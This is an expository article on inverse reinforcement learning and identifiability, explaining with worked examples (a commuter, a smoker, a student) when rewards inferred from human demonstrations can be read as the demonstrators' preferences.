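# Reading rewards inferred from human demonstrations as human preferences

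## What is inferred from demonstrations, and three things "preference" can mean

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to act as a person did. The training data are demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the situations someone faced and the actions they took, such as the GPS traces of taxi drivers. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), searches for a reward function that would lead someone pursuing it to behave roughly as the demonstrator did. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action.

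Researchers often read the inferred rewards as a record of what the demonstrator wants. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), for example, defines IRL as "modeling the preferences of another agent using its observed behavior". Whether a given reward function represents the demonstrator's preferences depends on what the method assumed about them and on what "preference" means, since the word has at least three senses that can conflict.

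### A commuter with two routes

IRL describes behaviour as a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time under uncertainty. Suppose a commuter can drive to work by the motorway or by the back road. The situations are home, clear motorway, jammed motorway, back road and office. At home the commuter has two actions, one for each route. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to the next. Choosing the motorway leads to a clear motorway with probability 3/4 and a jammed one with probability 1/4, while choosing the back road always leads to the back road. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present situation and action. The reward r is minus one for every minute of driving, so −5 on a clear motorway, −25 in a jam and −12 on the back road. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward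 one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance an 80% chance of the motorway when at home. The value Q of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards. Choosing a route costs this commuter nothing in itself, so:

Q(motorway) = 0.9 × (¾ × −5 + ¼ × −25) = −9

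Q(back road) = 0.9 × −12 = −10.8

In longer problems, later reward depends on choices the person has not yet made, so the calculation works backwards from the end: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the value of acting well from s′ onwards.

A commuter who always took the action with the higher Q would never use the back road, and a single morning on it would refute the model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that sets IRL beside its older cousin in economics, describe this as a problem of statistical degeneracy: people in the same observed situation do different things, and a strict maximiser cannot. The usual repair is the softmax choice rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential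 of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), summing over all available actions b

Here σ is the noise scale. The motorway scores 1.8 higher than the back road, so with σ = 1 the commuter is exp(1.8) ≈ 6 times as likely to take it, a probability of about 86%. With σ = 3 the ratio falls to exp(0.6) ≈ 1.8 and the probability to about 65%. The probability approaches 100% as σ shrinks towards zero and 50% as σ grows. (Some papers write the rule with α = 1/σ, so a higher α means less noise.) What this randomness represents in an actual person is contested.

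### Copying the policy, or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to imitate the commuter. It doesn't use reward or assume that the commuter is pursuing anything. It is ordinary supervised learning that predicts the action from the situation, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. If the commuter took the motorway on eighty of a hundred mornings, the model learns to predict an 80% chance of the motorway when the commuter is at home.

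Inferring a reward helps when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks make jams twice as common. The clone still predicts 80%, because nothing about the situation "home" has changed. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that even slight changes to the dynamics are likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function carries over and can be used to work out a new policy. Economists similarly distinguish "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, from "structural" models, which infer the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data give little indication of what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what the market would look like under other rates.

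Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), had two purposes. The scientific purpose was to model how humans and animals learn and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. The engineering purpose was to build an agent that acts well in a domain where a reward is hard to write by hand. Driving is the standard example, since a good driver trades off speed, safety, comfort and much else without ever stating how much each one counts.

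The reward must meet very different standards for the two purposes, and for the engineer's it can be wrong. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to the next car. If the learner's behaviour produces the same expected feature totals as the expert's, it must earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. So the learner can do as well as the expert without anyone finding out what the expert was trying to achieve.

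For the scientist, a wrong reward is a wrong answer. The same is true for anyone who wants to know what people prefer. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) had this use in mind when they described cases where knowing the reward is a goal in itself, "as in preference elicitation". In a post on the Alignment Forum, Owain Evans and a co-author discuss the most ambitious version, using IRL to learn human values for AI safety, which they credit mostly to Russell. An algorithm's success at the engineering task does not establish that it can do any of this.

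### How maximum-entropy IRL finds a reward

Every IRL method assumes a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. It then searches for a reward under which the planner would probably have produced the observed actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the maximum-entropy approach as the most popular. This approach writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(s, a), and looks for the weights θ.

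Many weights can fit the same behaviour, so the method needs a way to choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed matching the demonstrator's average feature totals while leaving the behaviour otherwise as random as possible, "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires". When each action has only one possible outcome, paths with equal reward are equally likely, and paths with more reward are exponentially more likely. A later refinement measures only the randomness in the person's choices given what had happened so far, Σ γᵗ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)], and leaves out the randomness of the world. Without this refinement, the method would model people as favouring actions with unpredictable outcomes, because those outcomes also add entropy.

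The algorithm repeats four steps. Suppose the commuter took the motorway on 80 of 100 mornings and met a jam on 20 of those 80. The only feature is minutes of driving, and σ stays at 1.

1. Solve for the policy under the current weight. With θ = 0 neither route has any advantage, so the softmax rule gives 50% to each.
2. Simulate that policy and add up the features. The motorway averages 9 discounted minutes and the back road 10.8, so the simulated commuter averages 9.9.
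3. Compare with the demonstrator, whose average is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 10.8 = 9.36. The gap is −0.54.
4. Adjust the weight by the gap times a step size. With a step size of 1, θ becomes −0.54, and a minute of driving now counts as a cost.

On the next round the policy takes the motorway 73% of the time and the gap shrinks to −0.13. The weight settles near −0.77, where the simulated commuter takes the motorway on exactly 80% of mornings. In problems with several choices in a row, the first step computes the policy with a "soft" version of the backward calculation, which replaces the value of the best action with V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). Gleave and Toyer show that the adjustment in the last step is also the direction that most increases the probability of the recorded actions, so the procedure is maximum-likelihood estimation, as a statistician would use for any other model of choice. Under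 that reading, researchers can also replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The feature-matching argument then no longer applies, though Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still justifies the principle as "choosing the least biased explanation of the data". The explanation is least biased only relative to the features somebody chose. Suppose the commuter takes the back road on some mornings because there is a good bakery on it. If driving time is the only feature, the model cannot represent the bakery, and those choices count as noise. The figure of −0.77 is therefore an estimate of how much a minute matters to the commuter, assuming that they care only about driving time, know the odds of a jam and choose by the softmax rule.

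### The smoker who wishes to quit

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. They argue that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. A reward fitted to a month of the smoker's days will be higher for lighting a cigarette than for leaving the packet alone, but that doesn't settle whether the smoker prefers to smoke.

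In the choice-based sense, the smoker prefers to smoke. A choice-based preference is a pattern in what a person chooses, regardless of their state of mind, and the smoker's pattern is clear.

A motivating preference is the mental state that, together with the person's beliefs, moves the person to act. For this smoker it might be a craving, a liking for the company outside the back door, or a wish to feel calmer combined with a belief that nicotine is calming. Any of these could produce the same record for the month, but if the smoker's friends quit, what the smoker did next would soon depend on which one it was. The wish to quit is also a motive, and on some evenings it may be strong enough that the smoker throws a packet away. A single reward function fitted to the whole month must either blend that wish with the craving or treat those evenings as noise.

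A considered preference is what a person would want if they were informed and had thought it over. This smoker would most likely want to be free of cigarettes. The present wish to quit is good evidence of that preference but is not the same thing, since some people learn the risks, reflect on them and decide they would rather go on smoking. Someone who already regrets the habit doesn't seem to be one of them.

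The ambiguity is easy to miss because the assumptions behind much of this work make it vanish. Rawat and Rust describe the goal of both literatures as inferring people's preferences "assuming they are rational". For someone with accurate beliefs, no lapses in planning and no regrets about their own motives, choices reveal motives and motives survive reflection, so one reward function could serve for all three senses. The smoker is a case where that fails. (Philosophers and economists also dispute whether preference is anything over and above choice, which is a further question.)

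### Four claims about a fitted reward

Someone might make any of four claims about a fitted reward. Each is stronger than the one before and needs more support.

1. **The reward summarises past behaviour.** This needs only a good fit, preferably to demonstrations kept out of the fitting. Ziebart and colleagues fitted 22 road features to trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks. On held-out trips, the route their model rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. That is a real gain. But the test trips came from the same drivers, streets and weeks as the training trips, and the researchers had first discarded about 30% of all trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They describe the result as the drivers' "collective utility function", and one set of weights for 25 people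 may not describe any one of them.

2. **The reward predicts behaviour under changed conditions.** With jams on half of all mornings, the commuter's fitted weight implies that use of the motorway should fall from 80% to about 11%. For that to come true, driving time must be what the commuter responds to, the commuter must have heard about the roadworks, and the way they choose must stay the same. A commuter who takes the motorway out of habit would fit the old mornings just as well and falsify the forecast. Such forecasts can succeed. Rawat and Rust point to Todd and Wolpin (2006), whose model, estimated on the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed.

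3. **The reward matches the person's motive.** Now the assumed planner has to be right about the person, including any false beliefs and habitual mistakes, and the features have to include what the person cares about. Successful forecasts help here but don't settle it. A smoker who craves nicotine and one who mistakenly believes that cigarettes keep colds away might both cut down by the same amount when the price rises. Telling them the truth about colds would change the behaviour of only one.

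4. **The reward matches what the person would endorse.** No log of behaviour is enough for this, however long it is and however well the planner fits, because the claim concerns what the person would want after learning and reflecting, and the demonstrations may contain neither. Suppose the fitted reward has the smoker's craving exactly right. A shopping assistant built to maximise it would keep the cigarettes coming, and the smoker would have good reason to complain.

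## Which other rewards explain the same behaviour

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from an ideal case in which the person chooses by the softmax rule, the analyst knows σ and γ, and the record of the person's behaviour never ends. The analyst can then find the policy π exactly by counting how often the person takes each action in each situation, and the dynamics by counting what happens next. But infinitely many rewards produce the same policy, and watching the same person in the same surroundings for longer cannot tell them apart.

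That does little harm to imitation but, as Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it matters a great deal to anyone trying to understand a person. (Not knowing the person's planner makes the ambiguity worse, but it is there even when the planner is known.)

### What softmax choices reveal

Take two actions in the same situation and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other. The softmax rule gives both the same denominator, so it cancels, and taking logarithms leaves:

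σ log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

For the commuter who takes the motorway on 80% of mornings, with σ = 1, the left side is log 4 ≈ 1.39. The motorway is therefore worth 1.39 more than the back road. The commuter would behave the same way whether the two were worth −9 and −10.39 or 100 and 98.61, so we can't tell from the record which values are right.

Cao and colleagues count how many numbers in a reward function the policy leaves undetermined. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each situation.

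People's choices don't reveal the overall level of value in each situation. This matters because the level in tomorrow's situation is part of what makes today's action attractive. We can use the choices to compare the total values of different actions, but we can't tell how much of each total comes now and how much comes later.

### Potential shaping

Let h be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and define a new reward:

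r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

The expectation is over the situations s′ that the action may lead to. Rawat and Rust trace the name for this change to the reward, potential-based reward shaping, to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. The person gains γh(s′) for heading into the next situation and loses h(s′) on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, when rewards count for γ times as much, so the two cancel on average. Over time, the only term left is the h subtracted in the starting situation, which is the same whatever the person does.

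The algebra is short. Try V′(s) = V(s) − h(s) as the value under the new reward. Then:

Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

The two expectations of h cancel, so the value of every action in situation s falls by the same amount, h(s). The differences between actions don't change, so the softmax rule gives the same probabilities. Putting Q′ into the soft value formula, V′(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q′(s, a)/σ), gives V(s) − h(s), as guessed.

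Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that any reward that produces π under the same dynamics, σ and γ has this form for some h, so the family is exactly as large as the count suggested.

### A student who dislikes studying

One member of the family takes no search to find. Set h equal to V, the value under the true reward. The new reward is then r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), which is Q(s, a) − V(s), and under the softmax rule that equals σ log π(a | s). So an analyst can always write down

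r̂(s, a) = σ log π(a | s)

and have a perfect fit. It would fit a chess master, a drunk or a coin. All the analyst has done is take the logarithm of the observed frequencies, and the result contains nothing that the policy didn't. It also describes someone who never looks ahead: under r̂ the value of every situation is σ log Σ π(a | s) = σ log 1 = 0, so there is nothing to look ahead to.

Suppose a student chooses between studying and resting, with σ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Studying costs 1 now and leads to a situation worth 3, where nothing remains to decide. Resting brings 0 and leads to a situation worth 0. Then:

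Q(study) = −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7

Q(rest) = 0

π(study) = exp(1.7) / (exp(1.7) + 1) ≈ 0.846

The log π reward is −0.17 for studying and −1.87 for resting. It reproduces the student's behaviour exactly, but it makes studying look more pleasant in itself than resting, by 1.7. The student actually dislikes studying and does it for a future payoff, which the log π reward includes in the immediate reward for studying.

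If the course stops counting towards anything, studying leads to the same worthless situation as resting. The real student then compares −1 with 0 and studies with probability 0.269, but the log π reward still predicts 0.846.

Two more rewards from the same family show how wide the range is.

| Reward | Studying now | Resting now | Situation after studying | Studies today | Studies once the payoff is gone |
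|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0.846 | 0.269 |
| Student loathes studying | −10 | 0 | 13 | 0.846 | under 0.001 |
| Student doesn't mind studying | 0 | 0 | 1.89 | 0.846 | 0.5 |
| log π | −0.17 | −1.87 | 0 | 0.846 | 0.846 |

The student's record fits every row equally well. This is a problem because the rewards lead to different behaviour when the dynamics change, which is where an inferred reward was supposed to do better than a clone. The last row is behavioural cloning in different notation. Rawat and Rust warn that a misidentified reward can fail in new surroundings just as a clone does. Their example is a self-driving car whose designers inferred its reward from city traffic and then sent it to drive in the countryside.

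The failure comes from the term γE[h(s′)]. In the log π reward, this term gives studying a bonus of 2.7 for heading towards the good situation, averaged over the old dynamics. The reward still includes that bonus when studying no longer leads there. The bonus would do no harm if the analyst had attached it to arriving in the good situation instead. Cao and colleagues note that the 1999 result was about rewards of this kind, which depend on where the person ends up, and that shaping them leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

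### Anchor actions

To get a single answer, the analyst needs n further facts, one for each free number. The most direct way is to know the reward of one action in each of the n situations. That action's reward is the "anchor" for the others. The usual candidate is an option to walk away, with reward 0.

Suppose the good situation is a job, which the former student can keep or leave, and the anchor is that leaving is worth 0, with nothing after it. For any action, the softmax rule implies V(s) = Q(s, a) − σ log π(a | s). With σ = 1, applying this to leaving gives V(job) = −log π(leave). If people in the job leave with probability 5%, the job is worth −log 0.05 ≈ 3. If resting and what follows it are still set to 0, the reward for studying must be 1.7 − 0.9 × 3 = −1, which is correct. The same principle applies in longer problems, but there the anchor action leads to other situations, so the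 analyst has to solve for all the values together.

But the inferred rewards depend on the anchor. Suppose leaving the job is really worth −2, because unemployment is miserable. The same 5% then implies a job worth only 1, and the reward for studying becomes 1.7 − 0.9 = +0.8. The wrong value for unemployment makes a student who enjoys studying appear to dislike it, even though both values fit the behaviour perfectly.

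Economists face this problem when they estimate firms' costs from their decisions. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) simulates firms that decide whether to enter a market and when to leave. To get a unique answer, researchers usually set one of three quantities to zero: the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entry, or the scrap value on exit. Data that could justify the choice are extremely rare. If fixed costs are set to zero, the market looks very profitable, so estimated entry costs and scrap values must be high to explain why firms don't all enter and stay. If the government then subsidises a percentage of entry costs, the model applies that percentage to an inflated figure and predicts that firms will enter and exit repeatedly to collect the subsidy. If scrap values are set to zero instead, estimated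 entry costs are too low, sometimes negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can even have the wrong sign.

An anchor can also be an average over several actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that knowing the average reward in each situation under some fixed way of choosing actions is enough. Another dataset can supply this average if it contains measured rewards for actions chosen in that way. The result also covers the common practice of making the rewards in each situation sum to zero. This gives a unique answer too, but the answer is wrong unless the true rewards sum to zero.

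### Restricting the form of the reward

A second way to remove this ambiguity is to allow the reward only a few parameters. The commuter's fitted weight was unique only because the modeller had assumed that the reward was a multiple of driving time, which ruled out every other reward, including log π.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer the reward in a textbook model of a firm deciding how much to invest. Even with demonstrations from two environments, one with more volatile productivity than the other, they could not recover the reward without restricting its form. When they required it to be a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. They knew that the true reward in their model had this form, whereas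 an analyst studying real people can't be sure that the form they assume is correct.

A popular restriction makes the reward depend only on the situation, never on the action. Applying it to the student, with the situation after resting still at 0, gives the third row of the table, where studying is no more unpleasant than resting, the good situation is worth 1.89, and half of students would go on studying even if it gained them nothing. The restriction is false here, since the student dislikes an action, but the fit doesn't reveal this. In larger problems, a failure to fit sometimes exposes the error. Cao and colleagues show that many policies fit no situation-only reward, because one set of situation values has to account for the choices among all the actions everywhere. A policy that does fit such a reward may still come from someone who cares about the actions themselves.

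### Watching people under different dynamics

The third way is to collect another kind of evidence, here by observing the student again after the course has stopped counting. The study rate is now 0.269, and log(0.269/0.731) ≈ −1, so studying in itself must be worth 1 less than resting. The remaining 2.7 of the original difference must come from the future, which makes the good situation worth 2.7/0.9 = 3. Together, the two study rates determine both values without any assumption about how pleasant studying is.

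Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two demonstrators share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics, or discount the future at different rates in a suitable environment, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The constant can never be recovered, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice. So even with two demonstrators, the reward has no natural zero, and their choices can't show whether what they chose is good or merely less bad than the alternatives.

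What counts as "sufficiently different" is a question of linear algebra. The reward must come out the same whichever environment the analyst computes it from:

σ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = σ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

Each combination of situation and action gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the 2n values V₁ and V₂. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1, which can be checked from the dynamics alone, without observing any choices. In 100 randomly generated worlds with 18 situations and five actions, every pair of environments met this condition. So did two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often a move went astray.

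Real environments often fail the test because they include variables that nobody can influence, such as the weather, market prices or customer demand. A person may love sunshine, but no action brings more of it, so their choices never reveal that preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the situation includes a variable that evolves on its own, no number of demonstrators in any number of environments will determine the reward, even up to a constant.

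That result is a smaller problem for predicting behaviour than for reading preferences. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid with wind, in which the reward stayed ambiguous however many demonstrators they added. But once they had four demonstrators, each facing different winds, every reward that fitted all four gave the right policy under new wind patterns. They show that predictions carry over to a new environment if and only if watching someone there would not have narrowed the set of rewards any further.

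All this assumes that the reward stays the same from one environment to the next, that people have noticed the change and adjusted to it, and that the frequencies are exact. If the course still counted but became 5% less likely to lead to the good situation, the study rate should fall from 0.846 to 0.827. If a small sample puts it at 0.837 instead, the same calculation makes the good situation worth about 1.4 and gives studying a reward of +0.4, so an error of one percentage point reverses the sign of the reward for studying. Cao and colleagues therefore say that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data produce only small errors in the answer, which isn't the case when the environments are nearly identical.

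### Why GAIL's signal does not transfer and AIRL's sometimes does

Two well-known methods train a learner against a neural network called a discriminator, but they treat the ambiguity about which reward explains the behaviour very differently. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the discriminator estimates the probability D that a situation and action came from the demonstrator. The learner receives log D as its reward, which trains it to imitate the demonstrator, but log D is not necessarily a record of what the demonstrator wanted.

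Rawat and Rust explain why that fails. The best possible discriminator outputs

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π are the discounted frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner visit each pair. Those frequencies depend on the dynamics as much as on anyone's wishes. Drivers spend a good deal of time at red lights. And when the learner finally matches the demonstrator, the two frequencies are equal, D is ½ everywhere, and the signal no longer favours any action over another.

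Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2018, builds potential shaping into the discriminator. Its score for a transition is

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and the discriminator computes D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)). The hope is that h will soak up everything that depends on the dynamics and leave the reward in g, which the analyst then keeps. In one test the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. The ant that relied on GAIL failed completely, while AIRL's reward let it learn a new way to crawl.

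According to Rawat and Rust, the proof that g recovers the true reward up to a constant assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that both the true reward and g depend only on the situation. If g may also depend on the action, a change in h can offset a change in g, so different rewards can again explain the same behaviour. The student's dislike of studying is a reward that depends on the action, so the proof does not cover it.

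These conditions are still incomplete. Cao and colleagues found that the original theorem did not state precisely what the available actions must be like, and that it is false on some readings. In their corrected version, two situations are "linked" if a person could reach either of them in one step from the same situation, and chains of these links must connect all the situations. The condition fails for a nurse whose day shifts always lead to night shifts, and night shifts to day shifts. If we add c to the reward of every day shift and subtract c/γ from the reward of every night shift, the nurse's choices stay the same, because the nurse never chooses between a day shift and a night shift. When the condition holds, the result extends to cases where the outcomes of actions are partly random, provided that each situation offers enough distinct actions relative to the number of situations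 they can lead to.

Like other methods, AIRL needs an anchor when rewards depend on actions. Rawat and Rust describe one used by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) in a study of people reading serialised fiction. Readers can always stop, and the study sets the reward for stopping, and the value of everything after it, to zero. This is reasonable for a web serial, though stopping may have a negative reward for a reader who badly wants to know how the story ends.

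### Predictions on which all the rewards agree

An analyst may not need to identify the exact reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues ask whether every reward that fits the data predicts the same response to a given change in the world. If so, the analyst can use any of those rewards to predict that response.

Adding a known amount to a reward passes this test. If studying becomes less unpleasant by exactly 0.5, all four rewards in the student's table predict a study rate of 0.900. Halving the unpleasantness of studying fails the test. The true reward again predicts 0.900, but the loathing student's reward predicts 0.999, the indifferent student's 0.846 and the log π reward 0.856, because the amount being halved differs between rewards. Percentage changes, which are common in policy, generally fail in this way. Economists who study gaps in the labour market also ask how one group would act if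 it had another group's preferences, and these questions fail too, with rare exceptions.

Whether the four rewards give the same forecast for an event can depend on what the analyst knows about it. When the course stopped leading to the good situation, the dynamics changed, and the four rewards gave four different forecasts. If the course still leads there but the situation is now worth exactly 3 less, all four predict 0.269. For log π, the comparison is then −0.17 − 0.9 × 3 against −1.87. But the analyst has to learn the 3, on the scale of the reward, from another source, because they could not infer the value of the payoff from the student's choices.

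Removing an option is also safe, as long as the dynamics of the remaining options stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues give the examples of a platform that drops an item and a clinic that shortens its list of treatments. In these cases log π predicts the new behaviour correctly, even though it is useless as an account of anyone's preferences. It also gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and γ stay the same. In every row of the table, the value of always studying is 1.7 higher than the value of always resting, because potential shaping shifts both by the same amount.

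When the dynamics change, rewards that explain the same observed behaviour generally lead to different forecasts, unless the form of the reward is restricted enough. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the restrictions in most published studies of this kind are strong enough to give a single forecast, but that forecast is only as reliable as the restrictions. They also find that two rewards can imply the same response to a policy but different effects on people's welfare.

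Kalouptsidi and colleagues demonstrated this with data on American farmland. Landowners choose each year whether to plant crops, and switching a field from one use to another is costly. An earlier model had set some of these switching costs to zero for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland resale prices to measure what the land was worth to its owners, and found that these costs were not zero. The old and corrected models still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions differed for a rise in replanting costs, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, and in some cases one predicted more cropland and the other less.

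## What the randomness in choices stands for

The calculations about the student and the nurse assumed that people choose by the softmax rule and that the analyst knows the noise scale σ. In practice, the analyst doesn't know σ in advance, and people's choices vary for more than one reason.

Suppose the commuter now takes the motorway on 73% of mornings. With σ = 1, this implies that the motorway is worth 1 more than the back road, since exp(1)/(exp(1) + 1) ≈ 0.73. At least four explanations of why the commuter took the back road on the other 27% of mornings lead to this same formula, but they differ on whether those choices were mistakes.

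### Four accounts of a morning on the back road

Economists usually assume that the person made no mistake. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust survey, an action is worth Q(s, a) + ε(a) to the commuter, where ε(a) is a part of the reward that the commuter sees and the analyst doesn't, such as a parcel to drop off on the way. The commuter always takes the route with the higher total. If the ε terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a stretched right tail) with scale σ, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that the commuter takes the motorway. So when the commuter takes the back road, it is the better route that morning. Back-road mornings are also as good as motorway mornings on average. The average hidden reward of an action when the commuter chooses it is −σ log π(a | s), which is 1.31 for the back road and 0.31 for the motorway,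 and the motorway's higher Q makes up the difference of 1.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assigns probabilities to many candidate rewards instead of picking one. It also uses the softmax formula, but Rawat and Rust point out that it treats the randomness as error. Under this interpretation, the motorway is worth 1 more every morning, and the commuter makes a mistake on the 27% of mornings when they don't take it. Mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, but otherwise the mistakes follow no pattern. Errors that repeat in one direction are a separate problem.

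Entropy-regularised methods add a term to what the person is trying to maximise, so that each step is worth r + σH, where H is the average of −log π, the measure of randomness used in maximum-entropy IRL. If this describes the commuter and is not only a rule for cautious analysts, then the commuter likes being unpredictable and accepts some extra driving time for it. Taking the back road is not a mistake on this account either. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their policies, and probably few do.

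*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives the formula from the effort of finding things out. Here the commuter doesn't know in advance which route is better today. Reading traffic reports would help but takes effort, and λ is the effort needed to remove each unit of uncertainty, or roughly the effort per yes-or-no question. The commuter decides how much to find out and then takes the route that looks better. If the two routes looked alike beforehand, the best strategy produces softmax choices with λ in place of σ. The commuter may then take the back road on a day when the other route is better, because finding out enough to avoid the mistake wasn't worth the effort.

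If one route looked better in advance, the probability of choosing a route becomes proportional to P₀ exp(v/λ), where v is today's payoff and P₀ is how often the commuter picks that route overall. If P₀ is 73% for the motorway, the commuter takes it 73% of the time even on mornings when both routes are equally good. An analyst who fits plain softmax to those mornings will infer a reward gap of 1 between the routes, though the gap comes entirely from how good the motorway looked in advance.

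The differences matter when someone acts on the fitted reward. Suppose the commuter gets a navigation app that always picks the motorway because its fitted reward is higher. The table gives the average value of a morning before and after the commuter gets the app, with the back road's visible reward at 0 and σ or λ at 1. The last row assumes that one route is better by 1 and that each route is equally likely to be the better one. It covers the mornings when the motorway is better.

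| Source of the randomness | Was the back road a mistake? | Average morning now | With the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards the analyst can't see | No | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Errors | Yes | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| A taste for randomness | No | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Cost of information | Only in hindsight | 0.62 | 1.00 |

So the app makes the commuter worse off on two of the accounts and better off on the other two, and the record of choices fits all four equally well. (The 0.62 is the same 0.73 as in the row for errors, minus 0.11 for the effort of checking.)

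When people make several choices in a row, the account of their randomness also affects which reward the analyst infers. In Ramachandran and Amir's version, the person values the future as though all their later choices will be perfect. With unseen rewards or a taste for randomness, the value of a later situation is σ log Σ exp(Q/σ), which grows with the number of options there. Suppose a driver is equally likely to take a lane that leads to one road worth 0 or a lane that leads to a fork between two roads worth 0 each. If the randomness comes from errors, the two lanes are equally pleasant. If it comes from unseen rewards and σ = 1, the fork is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the driver can pick whichever road suits them on the day. With γ = 0.9, the lane to the fork must then be 0.62 less pleasant than the other, or the driver would take it more often.

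Evidence can sometimes rule out an explanation of the randomness. Matějka and McKay show that in their model, adding an option can make people choose an existing one more often, because the new option changes what is worth finding out. This can't happen in economists' random utility models, where the randomness comes from rewards the observer doesn't see.

### Strength of preference and consistency

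Softmax choice probabilities depend only on the gap in value divided by σ, so the commuter's 73% could equally mean a gap of about 3 with σ = 3. Someone who cares a little and chooses carefully can make the same choices as someone who cares a lot and chooses erratically. Researchers often set σ to 1, which does no harm when they want to predict the same person in the same setting.

Fixing the noise scale σ at 1 does do harm when fitted rewards are used to compare people. Suppose two flatmates share a self-driving car that chooses a route by adding up their fitted rewards. One has taken the motorway on 73% of past trips, and the other has taken the back road on 95%. With σ = 1 for both, the first flatmate's reward gap in favour of the motorway is 0.99 and the second's in favour of the back road is 2.94, so the back road has the higher total. If the first flatmate's σ is really 3, their gap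 is 2.98 and the motorway has the higher total. The trip records can't show which σ is right, and fixing it at 1 for everybody in effect gives more weight to the preferences of people who choose more consistently.

This problem doesn't affect trade-offs within one person. If a minute of driving has a fitted weight of −0.5 and a pound of toll has −1, the driver values an hour at £30. With σ = 3, both weights triple but the value is still £30, so the analyst can compare it with someone else's.

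σ may vary even for one person. If each unit of information reduces utility by a fixed amount, as in Matějka and McKay's main model, people attend more closely when more is at stake. Tripling every payoff has the same effect as cutting λ to a third, so the 73% becomes 95%. But if people have a fixed amount of attention, the share stays at 73% when every payoff triples, so a noise scale estimated from trips to the supermarket might be wrong for trips to the hospital.

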